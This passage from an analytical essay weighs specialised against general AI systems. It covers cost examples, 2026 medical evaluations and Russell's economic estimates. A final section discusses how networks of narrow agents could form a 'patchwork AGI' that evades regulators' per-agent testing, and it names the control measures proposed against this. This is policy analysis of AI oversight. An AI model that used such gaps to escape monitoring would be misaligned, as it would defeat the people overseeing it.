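Goldfeder and colleagues favour specialisation for reasons of performance, not safety. They argue that a generalist spreads its resources too thinly and can suffer from "negative transfer", in which training on one task makes a model worse at another. This can happen when the tasks compete for the same parameters or require opposite adjustments to them. Some large models reduce the problem by sending each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, which the researchers take as evidence that even apparently general models work best by specialising internally.

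Using different parameters for different requests may be good engineering, but it doesn't make the product any narrower. A customer who can ask one model for both a poem and a computer program has a general system. Learning one task can also improve performance on another. Drexler's translator works better because it has learned about many other subjects, so a company might have to train a broad model to get the best narrow product. Someone could then steal or misuse the broad model.

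Cost is a better argument for specialised systems, but only for common jobs. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a specialised refund program costs $500,000 to build and 1 cent per claim to run, while a general assistant costs $2,000 to set up and 6 cents per claim. The specialised program saves 5 cents per claim, so it must process about 10 million claims to recover the extra $498,000 spent upfront. The importer will never have that many claims, though a huge online marketplace might.

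In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect demand for many cheap specialised systems because the most advanced models are too expensive for most tasks. Drexler's automated development would widen the market for these systems. If it cut the cost of building the refund program to $5,000, the program would pay for itself after 60,000 claims. But a development process that can quickly and cheaply build a system for any job must itself have general ability, so the savings depend on the generality that specialisation was supposed to avoid.

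### How the two kinds compare in practice

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, which greatly improved the prediction of protein structures in 2021. AlphaFold shows what a specialised system can do, but its competitors were other protein-prediction methods, so its success doesn't show how a modern general model would perform with the same data and effort.

Medicine offers more direct comparisons. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American doctors compared answers from OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, and three general models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The doctors didn't know which system had written each answer. The 620 main questions came from doctors using OpenEvidence. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.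 For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude and Gemini were both close to zero, and GPT-5.5 scored −21.

OpenEvidence had some advantages in this test. The questions came from its own users, the company sent out the surveys, and about half the doctors had accounts with it. On questions from a separate benchmark, its accuracy score fell to +14, which was still the best. OpenEvidence answers open-ended questions across 30 medical specialties, so it isn't narrow in the way a chess program is. Its success is better evidence for adapting AI to a profession than for building one system per task.

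Other medical results favour general models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which three general models beat two specialised clinical tools, including on real questions from clinicians. It also cites an evaluation in which adding clinical agents to language models improved accuracy only modestly, but in some settings used more than ten times as many tokens.

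*Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) tested models on photographs of wounds that were new to them. ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1%, both ahead of the specialised medical models. The medical models were smaller, which could explain much of the gap. A fairer comparison is between MedGemma and Gemma 3, its non-medical counterpart. Neither version of MedGemma outperformed Gemma 3, so extra medical training doesn't guarantee a better medical model.

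Outside medicine, the robot tests that Wallstreetcn described also had mixed results. Language models followed instructions better, but a specialised system handled objects better. The mathematical results of 2026 are less useful for this question because they didn't compare general systems with specialised ones, though many came from combining a model that proposed proofs with Lean, a narrow program that checked them.

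Combining general and specialist models may work well in some fields. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) proposes that in medicine, general models should do the reasoning, specialist models should interpret scans and signals such as heart rhythms, and clinicians should take part in decisions. The evidence supports keeping good specialist models, but gives little reason to think they could replace general models in all their uses.

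### How much would people give up?

Russell argues that general-purpose AI would bring far greater benefits than a collection of narrow systems, because it could carry out whole projects without teams of specialists. He illustrates this by imagining everyone on Earth being given the living standard of someone at the 88th percentile in the United States. World output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, without further revolutionary inventions.

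To value this extra income today, Russell discounts future income by 5% a year. For a constant income that lasts forever, that means dividing the yearly amount by 0.05:

($750 trillion − $76 trillion) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $13.5 quadrillion

Russell estimates that making everyone richer would be worth $13.5 quadrillion, or $6.8 quadrillion if the technology arrived gradually over 20 years. He does not estimate how much of that gain requires generality. If specialised tools could deliver a fifth of the $13.5 quadrillion, for example, general-purpose AI would add $10.8 quadrillion. The estimate also depends on robots far better than today's, because much of the work would be physical.

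Aguirre thinks people could get almost everything they want from AI without AGI. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay, he suggests giving powerful tools to the world's scientists instead of building a million artificial ones. He admits some cures would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". But people could still build AGI later, once they knew how to do it safely, whereas they might not recover from building it too early.

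As a rough estimate from Russell's figures, a ten-year delay would reduce the $13.5 quadrillion gain to about $8.3 quadrillion, a loss of 39%. Suppose that going ahead now carries some risk of losing the whole gain forever, and that waiting ten years would remove this risk. In purely financial terms, waiting is worthwhile if the risk is above 39%. With a discount rate of 1% instead of 5%, the break-even risk is about 9%.

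Both break-even figures are too high for a risk of extinction, because they are calculated as if the end of humanity were no worse than missing out on extra income. Useful specialised tools would also reduce the losses from waiting. On the other hand, people would die waiting for cures, and ten years might not be enough to make AGI safe. Whether to wait therefore depends much more on the size of the risk, and on how far waiting would reduce it, than on the exact number of trillions in extra income.

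### When specialised services join up

A ban on general models might not prevent general AI, because specialised systems can work together. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that no single agent could produce alone. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a coordinator assembles the report. With enough different agents, such a network could become what the paper calls a "patchwork AGI".

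Some researchers consider systems of cooperating agents a promising way to build AGI. *Position* (2026) argues that they are a more efficient route than making a single model ever larger. Drexler recognised in 2019 that linked services might unintentionally start to behave like a single agent, and called for more research on how to avoid this.

Regulators might not notice when a network becomes general. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the change could be sudden if someone introduced a better coordinator. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, in which better communication alone can produce system-wide coordination. Testing each agent separately would miss the change because the agents stay the same. The result is theoretical, so it shows what to look for but not how likely the change is.

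Aguirre would allow composite systems that are general as a whole, provided people can monitor and control them. His liability rules are harder to apply if nobody designed the composite. Agents from dozens of companies might find and hire one another, and each developer could truthfully say that its service was narrow. Tomašev and colleagues recommend watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members could solve alone. They would also keep agent markets separate from the open internet and real financial systems, and have people check outputs before they take effect.

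Separate services have one safety advantage, because people can inspect or block what passes between them. If the importer bought one tool to read complaints, another to judge claims and a third to issue refunds, he could approve each payment before it went out. But checking takes time, and a coordinating program could run all three tools without him. If he let it, he would again have a general assistant, made of parts that had each passed a test as a narrow tool.
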